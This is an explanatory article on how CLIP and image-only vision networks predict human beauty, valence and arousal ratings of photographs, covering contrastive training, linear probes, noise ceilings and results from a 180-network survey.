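# How well vision-language models predict human aesthetic and emotional responses to images

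## Human ratings, image-text models and how predictions are scored

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems trained on images and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the best known of those that learn by matching pictures to captions. OpenAI did not train it to judge whether a picture is beautiful, pleasant or disgusting, but researchers in psychology and computer science have used it and many other networks to predict how people rate pictures on those qualities. In the usual study, people rate a set of photographs, and the researchers average the ratings for each photograph and check how closely a model's predictions follow the averages.

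A language model trained only on text has processed a huge number of sentences that call sunsets beautiful or rotting food disgusting, so it can presumably rank sunsets above rotting food without training on images. People seldom write down why one sunset is striking and the next one dull, and a model trained on pictures and captions together might pick up that difference where a text-only model cannot. But if people do write down most of what moves them, learning from images may add very little. Deciding between these possibilities depends on which question the raters answered, what data the model learned from, whether the prediction method itself drew on human ratings, and how the score treats disagreement among raters.

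### What the raters judge

Much of the evidence comes from OASIS, a set of 900 colour photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)* (Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji, 2016) presents the photographs with ratings from 822 people online. They rated valence, which is how positive or negative a response the image evokes, and arousal, which is how intense that response is. A snarling dog and a skydiver may be equally arousing but sit at opposite ends of the valence scale. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) later added beauty ratings for the same pictures. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) uses all three kinds of rating in a survey of 180 neural networks, and reports that 751 people rated beauty.

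In the OASIS data that Conwell and colleagues analysed, each of the 751 participants rated only 223 to 225 of the images, which gives about 188 beauty ratings per image. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies, 2023), a comparison of twelve rated image sets, reports a similar figure of roughly 189. This is high for the field, since three of the twelve sets have only five ratings per image. The OASIS ratings are all on seven-point scales, and a model has to predict the mean rating for each image.

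Brielmann and Pelli, like Kurdi and colleagues before them, recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their average ratings come from samples that were more liberal, white, educated and affluent than the United States as a whole. Within their own sample, Brielmann and Pelli found almost no differences between demographic groups, except that women gave higher beauty ratings than men to 12 of the 14 pictures of nude couples.

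Valence and beauty ratings measure partly different things. *Tracking two pleasures*, an experiment with 36 OASIS pictures, chose pictures by beauty rather than valence on the grounds that valence ratings also reflect whether the content is good or bad. A photograph of a sinking ship gets a low valence rating because a sinking ship is bad, even if the photograph's colours and composition are pleasant to look at. A model can learn from enough text that sinking ships are bad, but whether a particular photograph of one is good to look at depends on the photograph. If verbal descriptions turned out to predict valence better than beauty, part of the reason could be how raters understood the question.

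All these ratings concern evoked emotion, which is what a viewer feels on seeing the picture. Software that reads facial expressions instead tries to identify the emotion that a person in the picture shows. A photograph of a boy laughing as he kicks a dog depicts amusement but evokes something closer to anger. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which deals with predicting viewers' emotions, makes the same distinction. It says that inferring an emotion goes beyond recognising a feeling in a face or a voice and requires reasoning about beliefs, desires, expectations and context.

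Raters need to be asked about disgust separately, because a low valence rating does not distinguish disgusting pictures from frightening or sad ones. Shirai and Watanabe, in *Open biological negative image set*, provide 200 mostly unpleasant pictures with levels of valence, arousal, disgust and fear, and assign each picture to disgust, fear or neither. In a Portuguese replication, *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population*, viewers rated valence and arousal from 1 to 9 and then chose disgust, fear or neither as the emotion the picture mainly elicited in them. "Disgust" can therefore mean a position on a scale or the share of viewers who chose that word, and a model might predict one well and the other badly. Shirai and Watanabe also report that for some pictures, especially in the disgust group, viewers were as likely to answer fear as disgust.

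The other image set in the survey by Conwell and colleagues has only beauty ratings (raters judged "aesthetic appeal"). It consists of art, faces, landscapes, and the interiors and exteriors of buildings. It has 512 images according to the survey's methods section and a short earlier version of the study, *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024); the figure of 562 elsewhere in the 2025 article looks like a slip. The set goes back to *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018), which found that people agree far more about faces and landscapes than about paintings and architecture. Individuals repeated their own ratings about equally well in every category, so the disagreement about art reflects stable differences of opinion rather than carelessness. One explanation,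 from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), is that the features of art and buildings have no clear relevance for most people, so nothing makes their tastes converge.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list starts from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. "Beautiful" must occur far more often than that, so captions that express opinions are probably common in the training data. OpenAI has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can count these captions.

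CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same with a caption. A final linear step gives both lists the same number of entries, and a rescaling makes each a vector of length one. These vectors are called embeddings. Because the embeddings of pictures and captions lie in the same space, CLIP can measure how close a picture is to a caption. It uses cosine similarity, which here means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

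Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict captions word for word. It learned slowly, probably because many different captions could accompany any one picture. Having it predict the words in any order made learning three times as efficient. They then gave it the easier task of matching a batch of pictures to a batch of captions, which made learning another four times as efficient. CLIP is a contrastive model because it is trained on this matching task.

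For a batch of N pairs, the procedure computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every caption j, N × N numbers in all. It divides each by a temperature τ, which governs how sharply small differences count and which the training adjusts along with everything else. Then it converts the similarities into two sets of probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

qᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ)

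Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for picture i, and qᵢ is the probability that it gives to the right picture for caption i. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average of the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/2N) · Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + ln qᵢ)

A batch of three shows how this works. The similarities here are invented.

| | "a beautiful sunset at sea" | "mouldy bread on a plate" | "a dog asleep on a sofa" |
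|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the sunset | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Picture of the bread | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Picture of the dog | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

With τ at 0.1, the first row becomes 3.0, 1.0 and 1.5. The exponentials of these are 20.1, 2.7 and 4.5, so the model matches the sunset picture to its own caption with probability 20.1/27.3, or 0.74. The probability is 0.53 for the bread and 0.58 for the dog. The columns give the probabilities of matching each caption to its own picture, which are 0.77, 0.51 and 0.58. The loss is about 0.49. Random guessing would give a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero. Training now adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to raise the three numbers on the diagonal and lower the other six. Most of the remaining error is between the bread and the dog, so their scores change the most.

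The real batches held 32,768 pairs. A batch that large will include other sunsets, and telling the first sunset's caption from theirs takes finer distinctions than telling it from a caption about mouldy bread. No one supplies a rating, so people's judgements of the images can enter training only through the captions. If people write "beautiful" under some sunsets and not others, the loss falls when the image encoder registers whatever visible difference goes with the word.

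To find out whether captions matter, researchers compare contrastive image-text models with image-only models, which are vision networks trained without captions. Some image-only networks learn from category labels such as dog breeds, so their training still includes a little language. Others are self-supervised and use no labels; they commonly learn by matching two altered versions of the same picture. Generative vision-language models, the chat systems that accept a picture and answer in words, produce ratings as written output. These ratings depend on the wording of the request and on everything the system has learned from text, so they cannot substitute for predictions from an embedding.

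### From an embedding to a rating

An embedding has several hundred entries or more, and none of them is labelled "beauty". There are two ways to get a rating from it. One uses human ratings of other pictures, and the other uses no human ratings.

The first is the linear probe. The researcher leaves the model as it is (in the jargon, frozen) and fits a weighted sum of its numbers to the ratings that people gave. Conwell and colleagues do this for every layer of each network, not only for the final one. Since some layers produce very large numbers of values, they compress those to 5,830 per image with a random projection, a method that approximately preserves the distances between images. That still leaves 5,830 predictors for 900 photographs, enough for an ordinary regression to reproduce every rating exactly and be useless on a new picture. They therefore use ridge regression, which adds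 a penalty for large weights. Writing X for the table of image features, y for the average ratings and λ for the strength of the penalty, the weights b are those that minimise

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

and the solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Testing is by leave-one-out: fit the weights on 899 photographs, predict the remaining one, and repeat until every photograph has had its turn. The accuracy of the probe is the correlation between the 900 predictions and the 900 actual averages. Conwell and colleagues set λ at 10,000 after trials on one older network, AlexNet, which they then left out of the main analysis. They usually report the best layer of each network, and choosing the best of many layers on the same pictures must flatter the scores a little. It should flatter all the networks in much the same way.

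A successful linear probe shows that the network's features contain information that predicts human ratings, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) call this reasoning representational sufficiency in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*. By this reasoning, the brain's process for judging beauty need not be more complex than the network's features plus one linear step. Because the probe's weights are fitted to human ratings, its success doesn't show that the network has preferences or that "beautiful" was a category in its training.

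Zero-shot prediction takes the weights from words. One embeds the picture, embeds two phrases such as "a beautiful photo" and "an ugly photo", and takes the difference between the similarities:

score = u · v(beautiful) − u · v(ugly) = u · [v(beautiful) − v(ugly)]

with u for the picture's embedding and v for those of the phrases. A picture with similarity 0.27 to the first phrase and 0.21 to the second scores 0.06. As the right-hand side makes clear, this too is a weighted sum of the picture's numbers. Radford and colleagues make the same observation about their zero-shot classifier of objects, which is a linear classifier whose weights come out of the text encoder. So a probe and a zero-shot score have the same form, and they differ in whether a few hundred human averages or a pair of phrases fixed the direction in which to look.

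That makes zero-shot prediction the stricter test of what a model has learned about "beautiful" from captions alone, but also the more sensitive to wording. Radford and colleagues improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before each object's name, and by another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates. Some names caused errors because they have two meanings, as "crane" does. Evaluative words are nearly as ambiguous. On most of their datasets, the zero-shot classifier also scored 10 to 25 points lower than a linear classifier fitted to labelled examples. A zero-shot score for beauty may therefore be low only because the phrase was poorly chosen, even though the embedding contains the relevant information.

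### Allowing for noise in the ratings

In the survey by Conwell and colleagues, the average image-only network predicts average beauty ratings in the Vessel set with a correlation of 0.671. How good this is depends on how closely those ratings would match the averages from a new panel, since no model can predict variation due to which people happened to take part.

Split-half reliability estimates how consistent the average ratings are. Conwell and colleagues randomly divided the raters into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings, and repeated this 10,000 times. Averages from half a panel are noisier than those from the full panel, so they corrected the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, which converts a correlation r between halves into 2r/(1 + r) for full panels. For example, a correlation of 0.76 between halves implies about 0.86 for the full panel. The corrected reliabilities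 on OASIS are 0.963 for arousal, 0.992 for valence and 0.989 for beauty. The corrected reliability for beauty in the Vessel set is 0.862.

Individuals agree with the group much less closely than groups agree with each other. A person's taste typicality is the correlation between their ratings and the average of everyone else's. Its mean on OASIS is 0.481 for arousal, 0.643 for valence and 0.752 for beauty, and in the Vessel set it is 0.461. Group averages are still highly reliable because averaging cancels out individual differences. If any two raters correlate at 0.3, the averages of two panels of 100 will still correlate at about 0.98. A model can therefore correlate with the average better than most individuals do and still fall well short of the highest correlation possible.

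Conwell and colleagues express their results as explainable variance explained. They square the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which gives the share of variance the model accounts for. They then divide this share by the square of the split-half reliability. For beauty in the Vessel set, this is 0.671²/0.862², or 0.450/0.743, which is about 0.61.

The square in the denominator is open to question. Suppose that each average rating is a true value plus noise. The reliability is then the share of the variance in the averages that comes from the true values, and the correlation between two equivalent panels estimates exactly that share. A perfect predictor, one that gave the true value for every picture, would correlate with the noisy averages at the square root of the reliability. Its squared correlation would be the reliability itself, and this is the classical upper bound.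 Dividing by the bound gives 0.450/0.862, or about 0.52. (The 0.52 is a recalculation from the published averages, not a figure of Conwell and colleagues, who do give results in a more standard explained-variance score in an appendix.)

Both versions are meaningful, but they measure different things. Dividing by the squared reliability compares the model with a second human panel of the same size, whose averages are also noisy. A score of 1 then means that the model predicts this panel as well as another panel would. A perfect model would do better than another panel, scoring 1/0.862, or about 1.16, in the Vessel set. The classical bound is the better divisor for a score called "explainable", because that word suggests a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

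The squared version is always larger by a factor of one over the reliability. The difference is small on OASIS, where a correlation of 0.746 for beauty gives 0.57 by the published method and 0.56 by the classical one. But the choice of method changes how the two sets of pictures compare. By the published method, the networks appear to predict beauty slightly better in the Vessel set than on OASIS (0.61 against 0.57), while by the classical method they appear to predict it slightly worse (0.52 against 0.56).

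Neither formula separates random error in the ratings from stable differences of taste. If half the panel loves a painting, the other half hates it, and both would give the same ratings next week, the formulas still treat their disagreement as noise. This matters most for art, where a typical rater in the Vessel set correlates with the rest at only 0.275, against 0.575 for landscapes. A model could predict the average rating of every painting perfectly, scoring 1.0 by the classical measure, and still predict individual ratings poorly.

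## Image-only networks predicting beauty, valence and arousal

Any model trained with captions has to beat the accuracy of networks trained on pictures alone, and that accuracy is high.

An early example is EmoNet, a vision network that sorts images by the emotion they evoke. In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) tested it on more than 25,000 images and movies and concluded that image content is enough to predict the category and valence of people's emotional responses. EmoNet reliably identified 11 of its 20 emotion categories. CU Boulder (2019) reports that it was more than 95% accurate for photographs that evoke craving or sexual desire, but had more trouble with confusion, awe and surprise. It could also reach a prediction from very little, classifying a black screen as anxiety and the colour red as craving.

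Kragel and colleagues built EmoNet to predict emotions, so its success doesn't show whether a network trained on an unrelated task would learn anything relevant to feelings. Conwell and colleagues designed their survey to find out.

### The survey of 180 networks

None of the 180 networks, 160 of which are image-only, was trained on ratings of beauty, valence or arousal. The main results come from 72 networks that learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Others learned without labels or on tasks such as estimating depth, and a small group learned from captions. Each network's score comes from its best layer, for all three ratings on OASIS and for beauty in the Vessel set.

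The table gives the average for the 72 object-recognition networks, with the raters' own agreement for comparison.

| Ratings | Average network's correlation with the mean ratings | Explainable variance explained | Average rater's correlation with everyone else's mean | Raters whom the average network outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, arousal | 0.688 | 0.511 | 0.481 | 78% |
| OASIS, valence | 0.663 | 0.450 | 0.752 | 17% |
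| OASIS, beauty | 0.746 | 0.570 | 0.643 | 74% |
| Vessel set, beauty | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.461 | 100% |

The article almost certainly swaps two of the raters' figures, printing 0.643 for valence and 0.752 for beauty. The discussion of taste typicality above gives them as printed, but the table gives 0.752 for valence and 0.643 for beauty. With the printed values, the average network would do better than the average rater on valence and slightly worse on beauty. The percentages in the table's last column imply the reverse, and the article's text says that valence is the only rating on which the networks fall short of the average rater.

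Many of the 72 networks are old, and newer ones do better. Conwell and colleagues averaged the share of explainable variance that each network explained across the four sets of ratings. The best network trained on the standard ImageNet collection, a Swin Transformer, scores 0.648. The same network trained on a larger version of ImageNet scores 0.673. The best of all 160 image-only networks, a ConvNeXt trained on that larger version's 14 million photographs, scores 0.729. (Dividing by the classical bound would give roughly 0.69.) Choosing the best of 160 networks on the same pictures inflates its score somewhat, but 0.729 is the score that a model trained on captions has to beat. About a quarter of the explainable variance remains for language, or anything else, to explain.

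Beauty is the easiest of the three ratings to predict. On OASIS, after correction for noise, its score is about 0.06 higher than that for arousal and 0.12 higher than that for valence. Many psychologists would have expected the opposite. On one common view, valence and arousal make up a "core affect" that is close to the body and needs little conceptual knowledge, while beauty requires thought. If so, networks that only process images should predict valence and arousal better than beauty. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy from core affect to beauty may be flatter than this view implies.

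The networks may also score low on valence because rating it depends on understanding what is happening in an image. In the photograph of a sinking ship, a network may detect the ship and the water but not the disaster. Noise in the ratings does not explain the low score, since the average valence ratings are almost perfectly reliable. If language adds information that images lack, it could improve predictions of valence more than those of beauty or arousal.

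### What the controls rule out

A regression with thousands of predictors might be able to estimate ratings from almost any large set of numbers computed from an image. To test this, Conwell and colleagues compared each of the 72 object-recognition networks with a copy that had the same architecture but random weights. No copy outperformed its trained counterpart on any rating. The average effect size (Hedges' g) was 7.43, which is very large by the standards of psychology and puts the trained and untrained groups more than seven standard deviations apart. The architecture and the regression together cannot produce this result, so the predictions must depend on something the networks learned in training.

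How well a network's features predict people's ratings depends on the task it was trained on. Taskonomy is a set of 24 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the same 4.5 million indoor pictures but each for a different task, such as detecting edges, estimating depth or the orientation of surfaces, or classifying objects or scenes. Object classification and scene classification took the top two places for all four sets of ratings. When the researchers resampled the raters 1,000 times, one of these two tasks came first every time. Learning to classify scenes therefore gives a network better features for predicting feelings than learning to estimate depth from the same pictures.

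The training pictures also matter. Even the best Taskonomy networks predict ratings much less accurately than networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Conwell and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of ImageNet's pictures. This is plausible, because a network trained only on pictures of the insides of buildings has had little training on subjects such as snakes or beaches.

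Within each network, accuracy rises with depth. The early layers of a vision network respond mostly to local colours and edges, and later layers combine these into shapes, objects and scenes. On OASIS, the most predictive layer is on average between 93% and 96% of the way through the network, and in the Vessel set it is 89% of the way. The correlation with human ratings increases by an average of 0.424 from the first layer to the last. The networks' success therefore cannot be explained just by the probe detecting colours and contrasts that people like.

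The early layers already contain the image information that the later layers use, since the later layers are computed from them. The later layers rearrange this information until a weighted sum can use it, which apparently takes most of the network for beauty and valence.

The 22 self-supervised networks in the survey, which learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, predict ratings as well as the object-recognition networks, which learned from human-supplied labels. Their average correlations are 0.688 and 0.685. This suggests that the predictions don't depend on the labels, even though some labels, such as those for weapons or insects, name things that people have feelings about. The best self-supervised network, trained on a billion images, explains 0.688 of the explainable variance against the ConvNeXt's 0.729, and Conwell and colleagues find no significant difference between the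 two.

Labels are therefore unnecessary, but categories may still matter. A network that learns to match two altered versions of the same photograph tends to group dogs with dogs even without labels, and Conwell and colleagues accept that their probes may depend on categories learned in this way. Human taste also affects the training data, because people decided what to photograph and how to frame it, and presumably photographed sunsets more often than car parks. Human preferences therefore have more influence on networks trained on such pictures than the article's phrase "affectless visual machines" suggests.

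The probe could still be working like a lookup table, where the network detects a snake or a beach and the probe has learned that people dislike snakes and like beaches. One can test this by predicting the ratings from image labels alone. A lookup could explain whatever accuracy the labels reach, but any further accuracy must come from differences between pictures that share a label. Conwell and colleagues report this baseline in an appendix, but the main text includes a relevant result: the networks predict beauty ratings for the faces in the Vessel set with an average correlation of 0.884. Broad labels could not rank these pictures, since all of them are labelled "face", though finer labels such as "young" or "smiling" might produce some of the ranking.

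### Matching the average better than most raters do

On OASIS, the average object-recognition network follows the mean beauty ratings more closely than 74% of individual raters do. On the Vessel set, it follows them more closely than every rater does. This comparison favors the networks because the researchers fitted the probe to the mean ratings, whereas they asked the raters how beautiful they personally found each picture. Someone who loves concrete tower blocks answers that question correctly by rating them highly, even if most people wouldn't, so the results don't show that the networks have better taste than people.

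Some arithmetic shows how much the comparison owes to averaging. Suppose that raters are interchangeable and that each correlates at r with the mean of a large panel. The average of k raters then correlates with that mean at

√(k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²))

For beauty on OASIS, r is 0.643, and averaging just two raters gives 0.76, slightly more than the average network's 0.746. For arousal, three raters give 0.69, which equals the network's score. For valence, a single typical rater, at 0.752, already does better than the network's 0.663. So the average network is worth roughly two people for beauty, three for arousal and less than one for valence. (These are rough equivalents calculated from the published averages.)

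The same reasoning explains why the network outperforms 74% of raters for beauty but only 17% for valence. Its own accuracy falls only from 0.746 to 0.663. Most of the change comes from the raters, who agree more about which pictures are pleasant than about which are beautiful, so each rater's answers lie closer to the mean. A high percentage can therefore mean that the network is accurate or that the raters disagree. Disagreement is mostly the reason in the Vessel set, where the networks outperform every rater even though their correlation is lower than for beauty on OASIS.

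### Weaker results for art, people and new image sets

The correlations behind the averages vary widely by type of picture. In the Vessel set, the correlation is 0.884 for faces and 0.451 for art. On OASIS, the correlation averaged over the three ratings is 0.756 for scenes and 0.608 for pictures of people.

Most of the gap between faces and art is probably due to raters disagreeing more about art, which makes the mean ratings less reliable. After correction for noise, the best ImageNet network explains 0.617 of the explainable variance for art, but the 95% interval runs from 0.253 to 0.977, so the true figure could be poor or nearly perfect. Disagreement is a weaker explanation on OASIS. Conwell and colleagues find that the differences between its categories persist for valence even where the categories' ratings are about equally reliable, so something else about pictures of people makes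 their valence harder for these networks to predict.

A stricter test is to fit the probe on one image set and apply it to the other. Landscapes are the only kind of picture that the two sets clearly share. A probe fitted to the OASIS landscapes predicts beauty ratings of the Vessel landscapes with a correlation of 0.45, and the reverse gives 0.47. Conwell and colleagues call these accuracies slightly lower than those within one set, but the drop seems larger than that. Within a set, the networks reach about 0.75 for landscapes, so the share of variance predicted (the squared correlation) falls from more than half to about a fifth.

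Transfer is worse between different kinds of picture. A probe fitted to the Vessel landscapes averages 0.311 across the OASIS categories, and one fitted to the Vessel faces averages only 0.055. Lack of data is probably not the main cause, because the networks predict ratings of other faces extremely well even though the Vessel set has only about a hundred pictures per category. The face probe seems to have learned what makes a face attractive, which barely helps it predict ratings of pictures of dogs or beaches.

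The transfer results fit better with a network that has a collection of more local regularities, some for faces and some for landscapes, than with one that has a single general feature for beauty. The regression would combine these regularities into one set of weights when it has examples of each, so any successful probe, including one that scores highly on OASIS, may not have found a general beauty feature.

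### Whether perception is enough

Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception may be enough for much of what people feel when they look at things. Many theories of emotion combine perception, bodily response and interpretation. For example, someone sees a bear, their heart speeds up, and they interpret the racing heart as fear. Psychologists disagree about how much each process contributes, and experiments on people can hardly separate them, since everyone who looks at a picture also has a body and thoughts. Vision networks have no body and, they argue, no capacity for deliberate thought. If the networks' features nevertheless predict most of the explainable variance in people's ratings, it becomes harder to defend the claim that these feelings depend mostly on interpretation.

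Conwell and colleagues stress learning. Untrained networks predict poorly, and networks trained only on indoor scenes predict less well than those trained on varied photographs. They infer that people's feelings about images are tied to what they have learned from long experience about the structure of the visual world. They are less sure about the mechanism. People may respond to departures from what they expect to see, or visual features may stand in for the practical value of objects.

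Predicting a feeling from a picture does not show how the feeling comes about. Suppose that fear of a bear depends on a racing heart, and that everyone's heart races at the sight of a bear. A network that detects bears would then predict the fear perfectly, although it has no heart. The prediction would succeed whatever steps led from the picture to the feeling, as long as the picture reliably set them off.

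Averaging the ratings weakens the inference further. A rater's mood, bodily state and memories of a particular beach all affect that person's answer, and the rival theories emphasise these influences. Most of them cancel out in a mean over hundreds of people, leaving the part of the response that depends on the picture. "Explainable variance" refers only to this part, so the ConvNeXt's 0.729 is a share of something that may be much smaller than people's full emotional response.

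In this design, the network supplies visual features, and human ratings determine whether a snake counts for or against a picture. The brain may divide the work in a similar way. Caltech's *How the Brain Creates Your Taste in Art* describes an experiment in which volunteers rated up to a thousand paintings over four days while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Areas of the visual cortex analysed qualities such as contrast, hue and how realistic a painting was, and the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, assigned the value. If that is right, visual features would predict ratings well even though visual analysis is only the first stage of the evaluation.

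Emotional signals in the visual cortex are also inconclusive evidence. According to *The Origin of Affect-specific Neural Representations of Emotional Scenes*, the visual cortex may code a picture's emotional qualities by itself, or it may receive these signals as feedback from regions such as the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion.

The objection undermines only part of the conclusion. Conwell and colleagues say that perception may suffice, not that the body plays no role. Their results are evidence against the view that average responses to pictures depend too heavily on thought or bodily change for visual features to predict them. The results cannot show which process produces the feeling in a person.

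To do that, researchers have to interfere with one of the processes. In *Direct perception of affective valence from vision*, Sadeghi, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this using a program called the Visual Valence Model. They trained it on nearly 8,000 emotionally charged photographs, according to their summary for general readers, *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World*. The model predicts whether a picture feels positive or negative from simple properties such as the proportions of its colours, without recognising any objects. It predicted people's responses to abstract paintings more accurately than their responses to photographs.

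The team then showed people realistic pictures upside down for a tenth of a second to keep them from fully recognising the content. Their feelings matched the program's predictions much more closely than when they had time to look properly. In brain scans, the program's predicted valence correlated almost exclusively with activity in visual regions, while feelings that depended on recognising objects also engaged higher-level areas.

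This finding is compatible with the layer results, in which simple visual features were the poorest predictors, if colour and layout have a modest effect on valence and recognising the content normally has a much larger one. But the two studies use "perception" differently. Sadeghi and colleagues mean a response to colours and shapes before anyone recognises the content, while Conwell and colleagues include recognising objects and scenes, which their best networks learned to do. Someone who considers recognising a snake to be conceptual knowledge could therefore accept every number in the survey and still deny that perception is enough.

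Experience can change the feeling that a picture evokes. The *Visual-Valence Model (VCA)* on Hugging Face, a separate program despite its similar name, simulates this change. Leem, Keil, Ding and Fang built it to reproduce Pavlovian fear conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus becomes frightening after repeated pairing with something unpleasant. A frozen network has no equivalent, because its features for a given picture never change.

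Predicting responses to pictures of people may require more than object recognition. A birthday party and a quarrel can take place in the same kitchen, and a network that recognises kitchens and people may have no feature that separates the two events. *Alignment of human behavior, brain, and AI models* warns that the evidence for vision as the basis of valence may not extend to complex social scenes, and tests this with scenes whose emotional meaning is partly independent of their visual properties and objects. *Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal* (2025) cites brain research on pictures of people in various settings, in which low-level visual regions responded only to the valence of the setting and a full appraisal of the image required higher-level processing. This would fit the survey's results on OASIS, where pictures of people were the hardest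 for the networks.

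## Whether training on captions improves the prediction

Captions often mention things that an image-only network has trouble detecting. People who post a photograph of a birthday party usually mention the birthday, so training a network to match the photograph to its caption favours features that distinguish a party from a quarrel in the same kitchen. If those features also help predict emotional responses, CLIP, which was trained this way, should predict ratings better than image-only networks.

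### CLIP against the best image-only networks

Conwell and colleagues included six of OpenAI's CLIP models in their survey. They fitted the same linear probes as before to the image encoders alone, so language could affect the predictions only through what the encoders had learned in training. The best of the six, ViT-L/14, explains 0.870 of the explainable variance (95% interval 0.857 to 0.881), averaged over the four sets of ratings. The best image-only network, the ConvNeXt, explains 0.729 (0.702 to 0.750). CLIP therefore leaves about half as much unexplained as the ConvNeXt. The intervals are well apart, and choosing the best from 160 image-only networks but only six CLIP models can only have favoured the image-only side. Dividing by the classical bound instead would give scores of roughly 0.83 and 0.69.

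The advantage is especially large in the Vessel set. For art, the best CLIP model scores 0.924 and the best ImageNet network 0.617, with very wide intervals of 0.637 to 1.195 and 0.253 to 0.977. The comparison is somewhat more informative than this overlap suggests, because both scores are divided by the same poorly estimated reliability, and an error in it moves them up or down together. The ratio of the scores doesn't depend on the reliability, and it shows CLIP predicting about one and a half times as much of the variance in the art ratings. Estimating the uncertainty in that ratio would require comparing the two models on the same resampled raters, and the article's main text gives no such comparison for art.

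These results don't show that captions are responsible for CLIP's lead. CLIP was trained on 400 million images and the ConvNeXt on only 14 million, so the lead might come from CLIP's larger and more varied training set.

The number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, though. The survey's best self-supervised network learned from a billion pictures without captions, more than twice as many as CLIP, and explains only 0.688. In a 2024 preprint on beauty in OASIS alone, Conwell and colleagues report 74.6% for a network of this kind and between 80.5% and 87% for OpenAI's CLIP models. But 400 million well-chosen pictures may be better for training than a billion others. OpenAI used text queries to collect CLIP's pictures across a great many subjects, so text influenced even the choice of pictures. A network trained on those pictures without their captions would keep that benefit.

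Across the two articles, CLIP's lead over the billion-picture network is about 0.12 for beauty on OASIS but 0.18 for the average of all four sets of ratings, so it must be larger for at least one of the other three. Valence is an obvious candidate, since rating it seems to depend on understanding what is happening in the picture. But the strong gains in the Vessel set could also account for the difference, and the published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

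CLIP's lead grows when it has to predict ratings for unfamiliar kinds of picture. *Pretraining Objective Shapes Cross-Category Generalization in Affective Image Prediction*, a 2026 preprint, compares CLIP with a network of the same family trained to classify the pictures in the larger version of ImageNet. Both were used to predict valence and arousal on OASIS. The researchers left out a whole theme, or a whole category such as animals, rather than one photograph at a time, and predicted its ratings from the rest. CLIP did substantially better in both tests, and its lead widened sharply when the entire category was new. Its features carry over to unfamiliar kinds of picture, which the ImageNet networks' features mostly fail to do. In the survey, a probe fitted to faces was nearly useless for other pictures.

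The preprint also examines the errors. The classifier's predictions bunch together towards the middle of the scales, while CLIP's errors are more scattered. Treating this as a separate finding would be overreading, because a regression tends to predict near the average whenever the features carry little information about a picture. The preprint presents the comparison as isolating the effect of the training objective, since the architecture is the same. But the training pictures also differ, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between CLIP and the ConvNeXt.

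### The same pictures with and without captions

Isolating the effect of captions requires models with the same training pictures and architecture. Mu, Kirillov, Wagner and Xie built a family of such models for *SLIP* (2021). The nine relevant here were all trained for 25 passes through YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures. They come in three sizes (Small, Base and Large) of the vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and processes the patches together.

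At each size, one model learned by self-supervision (SimCLR), one by matching pictures with captions (CLIP), and one by both. SimCLR's loss is nearly the same as CLIP's, but it matches each picture with a second, altered copy instead of a caption. The combined method, which gives the paper its name, adds the two losses.

Both articles by Conwell and colleagues use these nine models. The table shows differences in explainable variance explained, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of figures come from the 2025 survey and are averages over all four sets of ratings. The last column comes from the 2024 preprint and is an average over the three model sizes, for beauty ratings on OASIS only.

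| Comparison | Four sets of ratings, Small | Four sets, Base | Four sets, Large | OASIS beauty, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions instead of self-supervision | +0.041 (0.026 to 0.056) | −0.009 (−0.025 to 0.008) | +0.046 (0.028 to 0.062) | +0.0098 (−0.027 to 0.041) |
| Both instead of self-supervision alone | higher | higher | higher | +0.067 (0.037 to 0.096) |
| Both instead of captions alone | higher | higher | +0.121 (0.106 to 0.134) | about +0.057 (by subtraction) |

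Training on captions instead of self-supervision improves the prediction very little. In the survey, there is a small gain at only two of the three sizes, and for beauty alone the average gain is indistinguishable from zero. Combining captions with self-supervision improves the prediction at every size in both articles. An earlier abstract, *Towards Disentangling the Roles of Vision & Language in Aesthetic Experience*, reported a gain from language of about 10% with the images and architecture held constant, so the preprint's 0.067 is a lower estimate.

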